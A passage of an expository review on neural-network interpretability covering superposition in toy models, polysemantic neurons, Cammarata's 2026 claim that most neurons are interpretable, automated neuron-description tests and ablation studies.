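### Own dimension, shared dimension or none

In the simplest experiment, a network has two dimensions in which to represent five features of decreasing importance. When all five are always active, the network gives each of the two most important features its own dimension and drops the other three. At 80 percent sparsity, it represents the four most important features as two pairs, with opposite directions within each pair, and drops the fifth. At 90 percent sparsity, it represents all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

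At 80 percent sparsity, two or more of the five features are active on 26 percent of inputs. At 90 percent sparsity, this falls to 8 percent, so features that share dimensions interfere with each other much less often.

The loss also explains why opposite pairs appear first. When feature $i$ is the only active one and has value 1, its contribution to the loss is

$$I_i\left(1 - \text{ReLU}(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 + b_i)\right)^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} I_j\,\text{ReLU}(w_i^\top w_j + b_j)^2$$

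The first term is the error on the active feature, and the second is the false signal on all the others. If two directions have a negative overlap, the ReLU removes the false signal, so the overlap adds no error. Without the ReLU, positive and negative overlaps would be equally harmful. Elhage and colleagues also trained a linear version of the network, and it never represented more features than it had dimensions.

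A pentagon also has positive overlaps, because neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31. A negative bias can cancel this interference, and longer directions can restore the strength of the signal. But cancelling it completely would require a bias of about −0.45, and the network would then reconstruct a value of 0.5 as 0.28. The trained networks use a slight negative bias, which leaves some interference.

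The same pattern appeared with 20 features in five dimensions. As sparsity increased, the less important features began to share dimensions before the most important ones did.

To see how sharp these changes are, Elhage and colleagues returned to the smallest case, two features in one dimension. They varied the sparsity and the importance of the second feature, training ten networks at each setting. The network can give the dimension to either feature, or it can store both in opposite directions. We can calculate which of these three solutions has the lowest loss. If the second feature has relative importance $I \leq 1$ and each feature is active with probability $p$, sharing wins when

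$$p < \frac{4I}{2 + 5I}$$

Two equally important features should share if each is active less than 57 percent of the time. If one is only a tenth as important as the other, the threshold drops to 16 percent.

The trained networks mostly fell into the same three groups, with abrupt changes between them. However, Tom McGrath of DeepMind exactly solved a version without biases and found that some of the changes were gradual. He also found a fourth outcome, in which two common and important features point in the same direction, so the network can't distinguish them. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the main results.

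### The share of a dimension

A feature that shares dimensions with others has only part of a dimension to itself. Elhage and colleagues measured this part as

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{w}_i^\top w_j)^2}$$

where $\hat{w}_i$ is $w_i$ scaled to length 1. The sum includes feature $i$ itself, so a feature whose direction is at right angles to all the others has a share of 1. In an opposite pair, each feature has a share of $1/(1+1)$, or one half. In a triangle, each feature overlaps two others by −1/2, and its share is $1/(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14) = 2/3$.

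| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension of its own | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

In each row, the shares add up to the number of dimensions. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, proved that they can never add up to more. The proof can be put briefly. Let $G = W^\top W$ be the matrix of overlaps, and divide each of its rows by the row's length to get a unit vector $u_i$. The share $D_i$ is then the square of the $i$-th entry of $u_i$. All these vectors lie in the space spanned by the rows of $G$, which has at most $m$ dimensions. The $i$-th entry of a unit vector in that space can be no larger than the length of the $i$-th axis's projection onto it.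 If $P$ is the matrix that projects onto the space, this gives

$$\sum_i D_i \;\leq\; \sum_i P_{ii} \;=\; \text{rank}(G) \;\leq\; m$$

If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the share $D_i$ is the squared correlation between feature $i$ and the readout $w_i^\top h$ before the bias and ReLU are applied. So the ReLU may still recover a feature with a low share, as it did for two sparse features in one dimension.

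When Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the shares clustered at the values in the table. Opposite pairs were the most common arrangement over a wide range of sparsities. Some networks combined several shapes in separate dimensions. For example, five features in three dimensions formed a triangle and a pair, so each feature had a share of 2/3 or 1/2 rather than 3/5. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this neat geometry was at least partly specific to their small networks.

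### When sharing pays

Since the shares have a fixed total, Scherlis and colleagues treated them as a budget. A network should keep increasing a feature's share until giving the next increase to another feature would reduce the loss more. Several features can end up with partial shares if each increase helps less than the one before. If each increase helps more than the last, the best solution gives some features a whole dimension and the others nothing.

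They applied this to a network that computes something rather than only storing its inputs. The target is $y = \sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $x_i$, and the network has fewer neurons than features. Each neuron squares a weighted sum of the features. If the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

$$(k-1)\sum_i \left(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 - v_i\right)^2 + 2\sum_{i\neq j}(w_i^\top w_j)^2$$

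Here $k$ is the kurtosis, the average of $x_i^4$, which is high for variables that are usually near zero and occasionally large. The first sum measures how badly the network represents each feature's own effect, and the second measures interference. Higher kurtosis gives more weight to the first sum, so the network gains more by including extra features, even though they cause some interference.

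Sharing is optimal only if $k$ is greater than 3, the value for a normal distribution, and only for features whose importance satisfies

$$\frac{2}{k-1}\lambda < v_i < \lambda$$

The threshold $\lambda$ depends on how many features compete for the neurons. More important features get a whole dimension and less important ones get none.

Sparsity widens this middle range. A feature that is active with probability $p$, with values spread evenly around zero, has a kurtosis of $1.8/p$. When features are active half the time, only those with importance between $0.77\lambda$ and $\lambda$ share dimensions. When they are active 1 percent of the time, the range extends down to about $0.01\lambda$. If real features are this sparse and vary widely in importance, we should expect some to have dedicated dimensions and many others to share.

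The task also affects how features share dimensions. In Elhage and colleagues' network, the features usually formed small groups that didn't interfere with one another, so a suitable rotation could leave each neuron representing only a few features. In Scherlis and colleagues' network, all the features that shared dimensions formed one large group, and no rotation would make its neurons easy to label.

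### Sharing neurons

The hidden layer of the reconstruction network has no activation function, so it resembles a residual stream more than an MLP block. To test whether neurons can also share features, Elhage and colleagues trained another network to compute the absolute value of each input. Because $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, the obvious solution uses two neurons per feature. With 40 neurons, that solution covers only 20 of the 100 features.

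When the features were dense, each neuron served one feature. When they were very sparse, neurons served several features, and the network computed more absolute values than the obvious solution allows, though with some error. At intermediate sparsity, the same network had both kinds of neuron, and the most important features tended to have their own neurons.

Many of the shared neurons had one primary feature with a large weight and a few secondary features with small weights. Such a neuron's strongest activations nearly always come from the primary feature, so a researcher who looked only at those would wrongly conclude that the neuron represents a single feature. Elhage and colleagues noted a similar pattern in language models, where a neuron's strongest activations are often clear and its weaker ones more mixed.

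The experiment shows that ordinary training can find solutions in which neurons compute with features in superposition. It is weaker evidence against Linsefors's view that transformer MLP neurons avoid superposition, because a network with only one computing layer has no feedback of noise between circuits.

### Polysemantic neurons with width to spare

Neurons can become polysemantic by chance, as well as from a lack of space or the rotated codes described in the first section. Lecomte and colleagues showed mathematically that random starting weights can produce polysemantic neurons even when neurons outnumber features, as *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports.

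Before training, each feature has small random weights to all the neurons, and by chance one neuron responds to it most strongly. During training, pressure toward sparse activations, or noise in the activations, can strengthen the feature's connection to that neuron and weaken its connections to the others. If two features start with the same strongest neuron, that neuron may end up representing both.

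A simplified calculation shows how often this could happen. If each of 1,000 features were randomly assigned to one of 2,000 neurons, about 39 percent of the features would share a neuron with at least one other, even though 1,000 neurons would be enough to give each feature its own. With 10,000 neurons, the figure would still be almost 10 percent.

This kind of polysemanticity is called incidental. Unlike superposition under a shortage of neurons, it may bring no benefit, so removing it might not make the network worse. In a comment published with *Toy Models of Superposition*, Jermyn, Hubinger and Schiefer described a way of initializing and training small networks so that their neurons represent single features. At least in some limiting cases, they found no apparent loss of performance.

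Measurements of polysemanticity can also be misleading in language models. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that inputs that seem to express different concepts may contain the same word. For example, a neuron that detects the word "bank" would respond to texts about rivers and texts about money. A test that compares only the meanings of the texts would count the neuron as polysemantic, although it responds to a single word.

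### Features that occur together

Most of these experiments use features that are active independently of one another, but some features in real text are correlated. For example, "December" and "Christmas" often appear together. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on artificially correlated features. When there was enough room, the networks placed features that occur together at right angles to each other. With less room, they placed them side by side, and with still less they merged them into one. Features that never occur together tended to point in opposite directions.

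*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) used known features whose correlations came from real text. The features were the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common words such as prepositions. Each input recorded which of these words appeared in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs, and a network with the same design as Elhage and colleagues' had to reconstruct this input from a narrow layer.

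Words on the same subject formed clusters instead of spreading apart, and the months of the year formed a ring. Neighbouring months occur together more often than distant ones, and the same ring appears in the word counts before any network is trained. A linear readout recovered the months with an $R^2$ of 0.98, although no month's direction was at right angles to the others.

Interference between correlated features can be useful evidence, although the estimates in the previous section treated it as noise. If "December" is active, "Christmas" becomes more likely, so a positive overlap between their directions improves the reconstruction on average. If all twelve months are present, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel. The network learned to reconstruct the word "Beatles" almost entirely from such evidence. It hardly recovered "Beatles" when no other word was active, but the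 other words improved the reconstruction in 81 percent of the texts that contained the word.

This arrangement also needs smaller weights. If a network keeps $d$ features apart and uses the ReLU to remove interference, each direction needs a length of about 1, so the squared weights add up to about $d$. If the features vary together so strongly that their values nearly lie in an $m$-dimensional space, the network can project onto that space with squared weights that add up to only $m$. Training with weight decay, which penalises large weights, therefore favours clusters. In the experiments, the clusters were clear in a layer of 200 dimensions and weaker in one of 800, but weight decay restored them.

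The two mechanisms can coexist. In one network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout recovered the 522 most frequent words with an $R^2$ of at least 0.5, while another 4,073 words needed the ReLU to reach that threshold. More than half of the words fell into neither group. In a separate experiment with 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a circle, the features' directions followed that circle in very narrow layers. In layers with six or more dimensions, they instead formed the opposite pairs that Elhage and colleagues had seen.

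A ring in a trained network can also arise without superposition. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to judge the relative position of pairs of American cities, such as whether one lies north-west of the other. No two cities occurred together more often than any other two, yet the network arranged them as a map. It had represented the cities' coordinates as two numerical features, which form the map when plotted together. Accuracy fell from 98 to 93 percent when the researchers kept only these two directions, and to 22 percent when they removed them.

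### Interference in a small language model

In all of these experiments, the researchers supplied the features or the task, and so determined how sparse, important and correlated the features were. The experiments can show that ordinary training produces superposition and under what conditions, but not how much of it a large language model has, because nobody knows how sparse, important and correlated that model's features are. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition and the mixture of single-feature and polysemantic neurons to carry over to real networks, but were much less sure about the geometric shapes.

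In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a more realistic case, a transformer trained on ordinary text and computer code. The transformer has one layer, a residual stream of width 256 and about 2.9 million parameters. Its features are not known in advance, but the tokens it reads and predicts are.

The study examines virtual weights, which give the direct effect of one component on another through the residual stream. For instance, each of the model's 4,096 possible input tokens has a direct effect on the score of each of the 4,096 possible next tokens. This makes about 16.8 million virtual weights, but they all come from two matrices with only 2.1 million parameters. The virtual weights therefore can't all vary independently, and some may be large only as a side effect of how training set others.

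One such weight connects the token "IN" to the token "utions". It is the largest positive direct connection from "IN" to any next token, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. If training could have set this weight separately, nothing in the data would have favored making it large.

To find more of these cases, Turner and colleagues expanded the whole model into about 331 million virtual weights. They replaced the MLP block's neurons with 4,096 features from a transcoder, a second network that learns to imitate the block using features that are mostly inactive. They then scored the weights in two ways:

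- Effectiveness estimates how much the model's predicted probabilities would change without the weight.
- Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when the weight is removed. It is negative if the weight makes predictions worse.

For a weight $w$ that leads directly to the score of token $j$, the effectiveness is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\right]$$

where $s$ is the activation of the weight's source and $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to token $j$. A large weight can thus have almost no effect if the model considers its target very unlikely whenever its source is active. This is what happens with "utions". Other parts of the model push its probability close to zero, so the weight is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". It is also slightly harmful.

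Across the model, the size of a virtual weight was a poor guide to its importance. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, and within each type of connection the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful. Removing the least effective 70 percent of the weights raised the loss, initially 3.38, by only about 0.01, and removing the least effective 85 percent raised it by about 0.07.

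These percentages don't measure how much of the model is in superposition, because Turner and colleagues counted any ineffective or harmful weight as interference, and a weight could be ineffective for other reasons. The model's loss was still falling when training ended, so longer training might have removed some harmful weights. But the "IN" example is strong evidence that interference occurs in a trained transformer, because it involves only known tokens and doesn't depend on how well the transcoder identified features. The example concerns the residual stream, where the previous section gave the best reasons to expect superposition, and doesn't show whether MLP neurons are in superposition too.

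The model was still complex after interference was removed. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 48 percent were helpful on average, though many only slightly. About 2.4 percent of the weights would account for 90 percent of the total helpfulness, but that is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better choice of components, such as grouping tokens by language or part of speech instead of treating each token separately, would give a sparser description.

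## What single neurons respond to in trained networks

The oldest way to study a neuron in a trained network is to find the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. Until about 2020, researchers who did this mostly published neurons that were easy to label. Over the next few years, they found so many that were hard to label that much of the field stopped studying single neurons. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the difficult cases and that most neurons in large models are understandable. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce much of the earlier evidence and withdrew some conclusions from that work in the essay.

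### Early neurons with clear labels

In 2012, Le and colleagues at Google trained a network on ten million unlabelled images from YouTube videos, and one of its neurons came to respond to cat faces. In 2017, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews, and one of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was positive or negative. A classifier that used only this unit classified the sentiment of film reviews almost as accurately as one that used all 4,096. In 2021, Goh and colleagues studied CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. One CLIP neuron responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and images of the written word "spider". *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites all three studies as early evidence that neurons correspond to recognisable concepts.

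Researchers published these neurons because they were striking, so the examples are weak evidence about the thousands of other neurons in the same networks. *Curve detectors* reports a more thorough study of one family of neurons in InceptionV1, a Google image classifier from 2014. Each neuron in the family responds to curves of a particular orientation, and together they cover every orientation. The researchers tested the neurons with artificial images and also classified photographs that produced many levels of activation, not only the highest. Weak activations came from edges and angles, which partly resemble curves, so any unrelated second function would have to be rare.

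A neuron with a clear label isn't necessarily special, because other directions in the same layer might be just as easy to label. Early comparisons gave conflicting results. *How to understand “individual neurons are the basis directions of activation space”?* quotes a summary of them from the journal Distill: Szegedy and colleagues found random directions about as meaningful as neurons, but Bau, Zhou and colleagues later found that neurons were interpretable more often.

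### Cat faces, car fronts and the scores of 2023

The best-known hard-to-interpret neuron is also in InceptionV1. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) showed in *Zoom In* that neuron 55 in layer 4e responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual interpretation, given in AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons*, is that cats and cars have no relevant feature in common, as far as anyone can tell, and the neuron acquired two unrelated features.

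*Zoom In* also described the circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition. One neuron detected cars, and in the next layer its signal spread over several neurons that seemed to detect dogs. Olah and colleagues thought the network was storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons, from which a later layer could recover it. The deepest layers were even harder to interpret, and almost none of the neurons in the last layer had an obvious meaning.

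The evidence from language models was mixed. In a 2023 study, Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probes, which are classifiers that predict a property of the text from only a few neurons, or just one. Some neurons in the middle layers predicted a property well on their own, such as whether the text was in French. Many neurons in the early layers responded to a variety of unrelated phrases, and a probe had to combine several of them to detect any one phrase reliably. This looks like Thorpe's example of a code in which colours share neurons. Shone and Dunlap list the study among the reasons researchers moved away from studying single neurons.

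Two other projects in 2023 scored large numbers of neurons instead of searching for good examples, and Cammarata reports the results of both. At Anthropic, Bricken and colleagues rated neurons in a small one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. At OpenAI, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues automated the process. GPT-4 read texts that had activated a neuron in the older model GPT-2 and wrote a description of the neuron. The researchers then tested how well GPT-4 could predict the neuron's activations from the description alone. By their most generous measure, about 1.7 percent of neurons were interpretable.

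These low scores have explanations other than superposition. A one-layer model with only a few hundred neurons has to cover all kinds of text, so its neurons would be hard to label under almost any theory. The 1.7 percent is the share of neurons that GPT-4 could describe accurately. A better explainer might have described more, so it is a lower limit on the share with a describable function.

### A second look at InceptionV1

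Cammarata's strongest evidence concerns the same InceptionV1 examples. In the new account, the cat-and-car neuron detects a sharp shape that opens outward like a V. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026), the neuron also responds to fox faces and to flames or jets of water that spread as they rise, while rounded shapes suppress it.

Researchers had missed this partly because of how they made images to represent each neuron. They used feature visualization, in which an algorithm repeatedly alters an image to increase the neuron's activation. According to 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, another Chinese account of the essay, this could mislead because InceptionV1 was trained on many photographs of cats and dogs, so the algorithm tended to add whiskers and fur even when the neuron was responding to something else. Cammarata constrained the algorithm to activate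 the earlier layers in the way real photographs do, and looked at what suppresses each neuron.

The "dog" neurons in the car circuit also have a simpler explanation. According to 雷峰网, they detect whether an object faces the camera and is symmetrical, which is true of cars seen from the front and of many dogs in photographs. Later layers use this pose information to recognise both. If the network had encoded "car" in a combination of dog neurons, some later neuron would have to read that combination, and Cammarata found none that did. The essay adds that nobody seems to have published a second circuit of this kind.

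The V-shape explanation is convincing because it predicts that things other than cats and cars will activate the neuron, and flames and water jets do. Plain artificial shapes, like those researchers drew for the curve detectors, would test it further. A comment published with *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes how a label can be hard to find. Suppose a direction in a model tracks entropy. A researcher who had never studied thermodynamics would see it rise when a gas gets warmer and also when two gases mix, and might conclude that it represents two unrelated things.

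### Better layers and smaller layers

Changing the architecture had the largest effect. Cammarata kept the model size and training data of InceptionV1 but used a newer design, and 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. DeepTech深科技 identifies the design as ConvNeXt, whose residual connections let each layer add to the output of earlier layers instead of replacing it. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were interpretable throughout.

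The new network was no larger than the old one, so a shortage of neurons alone can't easily explain why the old network's last layer was confusing. Cammarata's explanation is that the old architecture made the late layers "overflow". An older study of AlexNet, another image classifier without residual connections, is consistent with this. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that people had more trouble understanding AlexNet's most important neurons than the directions along which its activations vary most.

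However, a network with residual connections can also store many features in overlapping directions in the residual stream, while each neuron computes something simple. Linsefors expects this arrangement in transformers. So the result is good evidence that neurons can be clean without extra width, but it doesn't rule out superposition in the network.

In another experiment, Cammarata reduced layer 3b of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network again from scratch. InceptionV1 has no residual connections, so information could not bypass the layer. 雷峰网 and DeepTech深科技 both report that each of the ten neurons covered a broader but coherent category. For example, one neuron responded to curves and rings, replacing about ten neurons that had each detected a curve at a particular angle. If a network packs unrelated features together when it runs out of neurons, these ten should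 have been confusing mixtures.

The small networks in the previous section shared dimensions between unrelated features only when those features were sparse, and when dimensions were very scarce, they merged features that often occurred together. Curves are common in photographs, and a single outline usually contains several angles of curve, so Elhage and colleagues' theory might also predict broad curve neurons here. A layer of rarer and less related features, perhaps late in a language model, would distinguish the two theories better.

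### Recursive generalization

Some neurons in current models still respond to odd mixtures of patterns. Cammarata attributes most of these to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron learns to respond to one pattern during training, then to related patterns as well, then to patterns related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". Later in training it also responded to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each new pattern is related to the last, but someone who saw only the first and last patterns would call the neuron polysemantic.

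In superposition, as Cammarata describes it, a network combines unrelated features in a neuron because they rarely interfere. Knowing one of the neuron's features therefore tells a researcher almost nothing about the others, whereas under recursive generalization the researcher can look nearby for the rest.

A determined researcher can connect almost any two concepts in a few steps. 雷峰网 gives the example of a neuron that begins with yellow rapeseed flowers and passes through yellow objects, round objects and a dog in a field of flowers before it reaches broccoli. A chain like this could be the neuron's real history or a story someone made up afterwards. Snapshots from training are much better evidence, because they show whether the neuron acquired the patterns in that order. Cammarata reports watching neurons grow in this way, including the least legible ones in a retrained InceptionV1. As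 a control, researchers could mix the activating texts of two randomly chosen neurons and test how often an AI agent still finds a plausible chain between them.

Recursive generalization also doesn't explain how the rest of the network handles a neuron with several branches. If a neuron activates for both "iy" and "do it yourself", its output alone doesn't show which one was present. If a later layer needs that information, other neurons have to provide it, just as they would if the two patterns were unrelated.

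### What counts as one job

Based on preliminary audits of Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Models with up to trillions of parameters gave similar results.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Many recent models use a gated version of the MLP block, in which a neuron's activation is

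$$a = \text{SiLU}(g^\top h)\,(u^\top h)$$

Here $h$ is the residual-stream vector, and $g$ and $u$ are learned weight vectors. SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, so the first factor acts as a gate that stays near zero unless $g^\top h$ is positive. The second factor can have either sign, so the same neuron can have large positive activations on some inputs and large negative ones on others.

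When each pole is counted separately, a neuron that represents one thing at its positive pole and an unrelated thing at its negative pole counts as two poles that each represent one thing. If 90 percent of poles represented one thing and the two poles of a neuron were independent, 81 percent of neurons would represent exactly one thing at each pole. Some of these neurons would still represent two different things in total. Counting poles is reasonable if the aim is a readable description, because a researcher can describe each sign separately, but the result doesn't quite mean that 90 percent of neurons represent one thing.

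The other difficulty is deciding whether two things count as one job. *NeuronScope* (2026) presents a method for grouping a neuron's activating texts by meaning and describing each group separately. One neuron it studied responded both to expressions of cause and to uses of prepositions, which one auditor might count as two jobs and another as a single grammatical function. Cammarata accepts that the percentage depends on such choices, including whether the same idiom in two languages is one thing, and recommends treating it as a rough guide. On this view, the reason things share a neuron matters more. In the small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97 percent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when judged by their strong activations.

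With 200 randomly chosen neurons, a share of 90 percent would have a statistical uncertainty of about four percentage points in either direction. Disagreement over the definition could change the figure much more. Comparing the answers of independent auditors who used one written definition and didn't see each other's answers would show how large this effect is. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) announced a labelling study to test the 90 percent estimate.

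Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 MLP neurons each, which gives about 3.3 million poles at two per neuron. Even if only 2 to 4 percent of them are not understood, that is still between 65,000 and 130,000 poles.

Critics have objected to how much the essay appears to promise. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of leading models' inner workings. His estimate could be right even if most neurons have one describable function, because understanding a model also requires knowing how millions of neurons combine to produce an answer.

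### Predicting a neuron from its description

A description of what a neuron responds to is more convincing if it predicts new activations, and AI agents now make it possible to test this for many neurons. In the tests that DeepTech深科技 describes, one agent studies a neuron and writes a description. A second agent sees only the description and writes new texts that should activate the neuron, and others on similar subjects that should not. In a test of 200 random neurons, 76 percent of the texts meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, excluding descriptions that the researchers could not properly evaluate. Only 11 percent of the texts on similar subjects activated it.

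Tigges and colleagues, a Goodfire team that includes Cammarata, published a more technical study in November 2026 of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLP blocks. They tested the neuron descriptions in several ways. A judge model given the descriptions could tell passages that activated a neuron from random passages with 95 percent accuracy. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

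Random text is a fairly easy comparison. If a neuron responds to Colorado, the much vaguer description "American states" would also separate its texts from most random passages. The near misses in the test of 200 neurons are therefore more informative, and the descriptions still did well on them. Accuracy on a test with equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages can also overstate how useful a description is in practice. If a neuron activates strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge makes errors 5 percent of the time on both kinds of passage, the judge will raise about 50 false alarms for every correct detection.

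In the hardest test, simulation, the researchers turned a neuron off, which worsened the model's performance, and then replaced its activations with values predicted from the description, token by token. For strong activations, this restored 73 percent of the lost performance that the test could restore. For example, if turning a neuron off lowered performance by ten units and the best possible replacement restored eight, the description would restore about 5.8. This test is stricter than checking whether a description sounds right, because the predicted values have to be good enough for the rest of the network to use. The result also shows that the description misses a substantial part of what the neuron does.

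Such tests need controls because several common interpretability methods have produced plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reviews these cases. Its title refers to a brain-imaging experiment in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

Tigges and colleagues included random directions as baselines in their study of what neurons compute. These baselines test whether neurons are better units to describe than arbitrary combinations of neurons, while the random passages in the detection test only test whether a description fits a neuron's inputs better than it fits other text. The comparison with random directions has to cover more than a few top examples, because a neuron that occasionally activates extremely strongly can dominate the strongest activations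 of many random directions, which will then seem to share its meaning.

Goodfire's choice of a mixture-of-experts model may also have affected how selective the neurons looked. In two other such models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked unusually selective only when measured on the tokens that the router sent to them. The neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method grouped the tokens instead, so much of the apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens beforehand. However, inneratom-ai did not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity. The finding also does not explain the results of the Qwen3-32B audit, since that model has no router.

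### Strong activations and the choice of text

Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence when their activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, and that descriptions of neurons are most precise in those ranges. They also grouped the cases in which a neuron is active into "modes". Within a mode, the same kinds of neurons activate the neuron, and later neurons use its output in the same way. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, but Tigges and colleagues concluded that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

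Focusing on strong activations could hide superposition. In Elhage and colleagues' absolute-value networks, the shared neurons combined a primary feature with weaker secondary ones, and an audit like Cammarata's would probably find one main role for each neuron. Weak activations matter less if the network barely uses them, and in Goodfire's model, turning off the weakest 92.2 percent raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. This result supports describing strong activations first, but it doesn't show what the weak ones represent.

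Cammarata looked at some weak activations and found that they were usually related to the strong ones. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its apparently unrelated activations occurred when "boat" was about to come next. The analysis tool had missed this connection because it used only the preceding text. These examples support the essay's account, though a systematic sample of weak activations would be much stronger evidence.

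The choice of text can also mislead researchers. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in the language model BERT. The sentences that activated a neuron most strongly often shared an obvious theme, but the top sentences for the same neuron in a different collection of text often shared a different, equally obvious theme. Each collection contained only part of what the neuron responded to, so a researcher who used just one would have been confident in a wrong interpretation.

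Goodfire's much larger collection reduces this risk. The texts the second agent writes also help, because they don't have to come from the data used to write the description. But they test patterns already in the description, so they are unlikely to reveal a second pattern that the description's author never saw. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) responds to both Goodfire publications with a reminder that one purpose of interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A description that works on ordinary text may fail in such situations, which rarely appear in ordinary text.

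### What a neuron adds

All the methods so far depend mainly on what activates a neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron contributes to the output. A neuron with activation $a$ adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is its column of $W_2$ and never changes after training. They call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" because the context determines only when the neuron adds $w$, how strongly, and with which sign.

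The "John" neuron described earlier shows why the sign of the activation can change the interpretation. An automated description of what activates it doesn't mention John. The neuron's gate opens only for negative activations, so in practice it adds $-w$. A researcher who interpreted $w$ without checking the sign would get the wrong answer.

Shone and Dunlap read these vectors with a tool called the J-lens. For each layer, it estimates how a small change in the residual stream would affect the model's output, averages this effect over many positions in text, and expresses the result in words. They used it to reach the estimate given earlier, that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

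Because the vector is fixed, this finding is stronger evidence against superposition than it first appears. A neuron that served two unrelated features by adding the direction for both would add both whenever either feature activated it, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted part. A sample of single inputs could therefore detect the sharing, even if the two features never occurred together. The exception is a neuron that uses its positive pole for one feature and its negative pole for another, since it adds only one of them at a time.

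The estimate still depends on what the J-lens can detect. If a neuron contributed a tiny amount to each of a hundred features, as in some constructions for computing in superposition, the lens might show a weak, unclear mixture instead of two distinct concepts. Noise from some text positions also corrupts the lens's averages, according to Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) in *Circuits Updates*. Their improved version mostly discards the groups of activations that give poor readings.

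Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. This addresses another objection to studying neurons, that representations seem to change from layer to layer. If the same direction meant "French" in layer 10 and something else in layer 20, a researcher would have to relabel each neuron's output at every later layer. The result is compatible with the earlier finding that the stream's coordinate axes carry little meaning. A neuron's vector usually has weights on many coordinates, so its direction can keep its meaning even though none of those coordinates has a clear meaning.

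## What a network loses when neurons are switched off

A neuron can have a clear label and still have no effect on the network's output. To test whether a network uses a neuron, researchers ablate it by replacing its activation with a fixed value, then measure how the output changes. The fixed value is usually zero (zero ablation) or the neuron's average activation over a set of inputs (mean ablation).

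Replacing a neuron's output with either zero or its average can put the network in a state that no real input would produce. If a neuron outputs 0 on half of all inputs and 10 on the other half, it never outputs its average of 5. Zero is the unnatural value for a neuron that always outputs about 5. Similarly, if a network represents the seven days of the week as points on a circle, their average is the centre, which represents no day. Later layers were not trained on such inputs, so some of the damage from an ablation may come from the strange input rather than from the missing information.

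### Selective units in image classifiers

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether the units that look most meaningful are also the most important. They measured each unit's class selectivity, which is how much more strongly it responds to one class of image than to the others. They then ablated the unit and measured how much the loss rose. In networks that recognise handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095, and ablating many of the highly selective units barely raised the loss. DeepMind (2018) also reported, in a summary of the work, that networks which generalise well rely much less on individual neurons than networks which memorise their training data.

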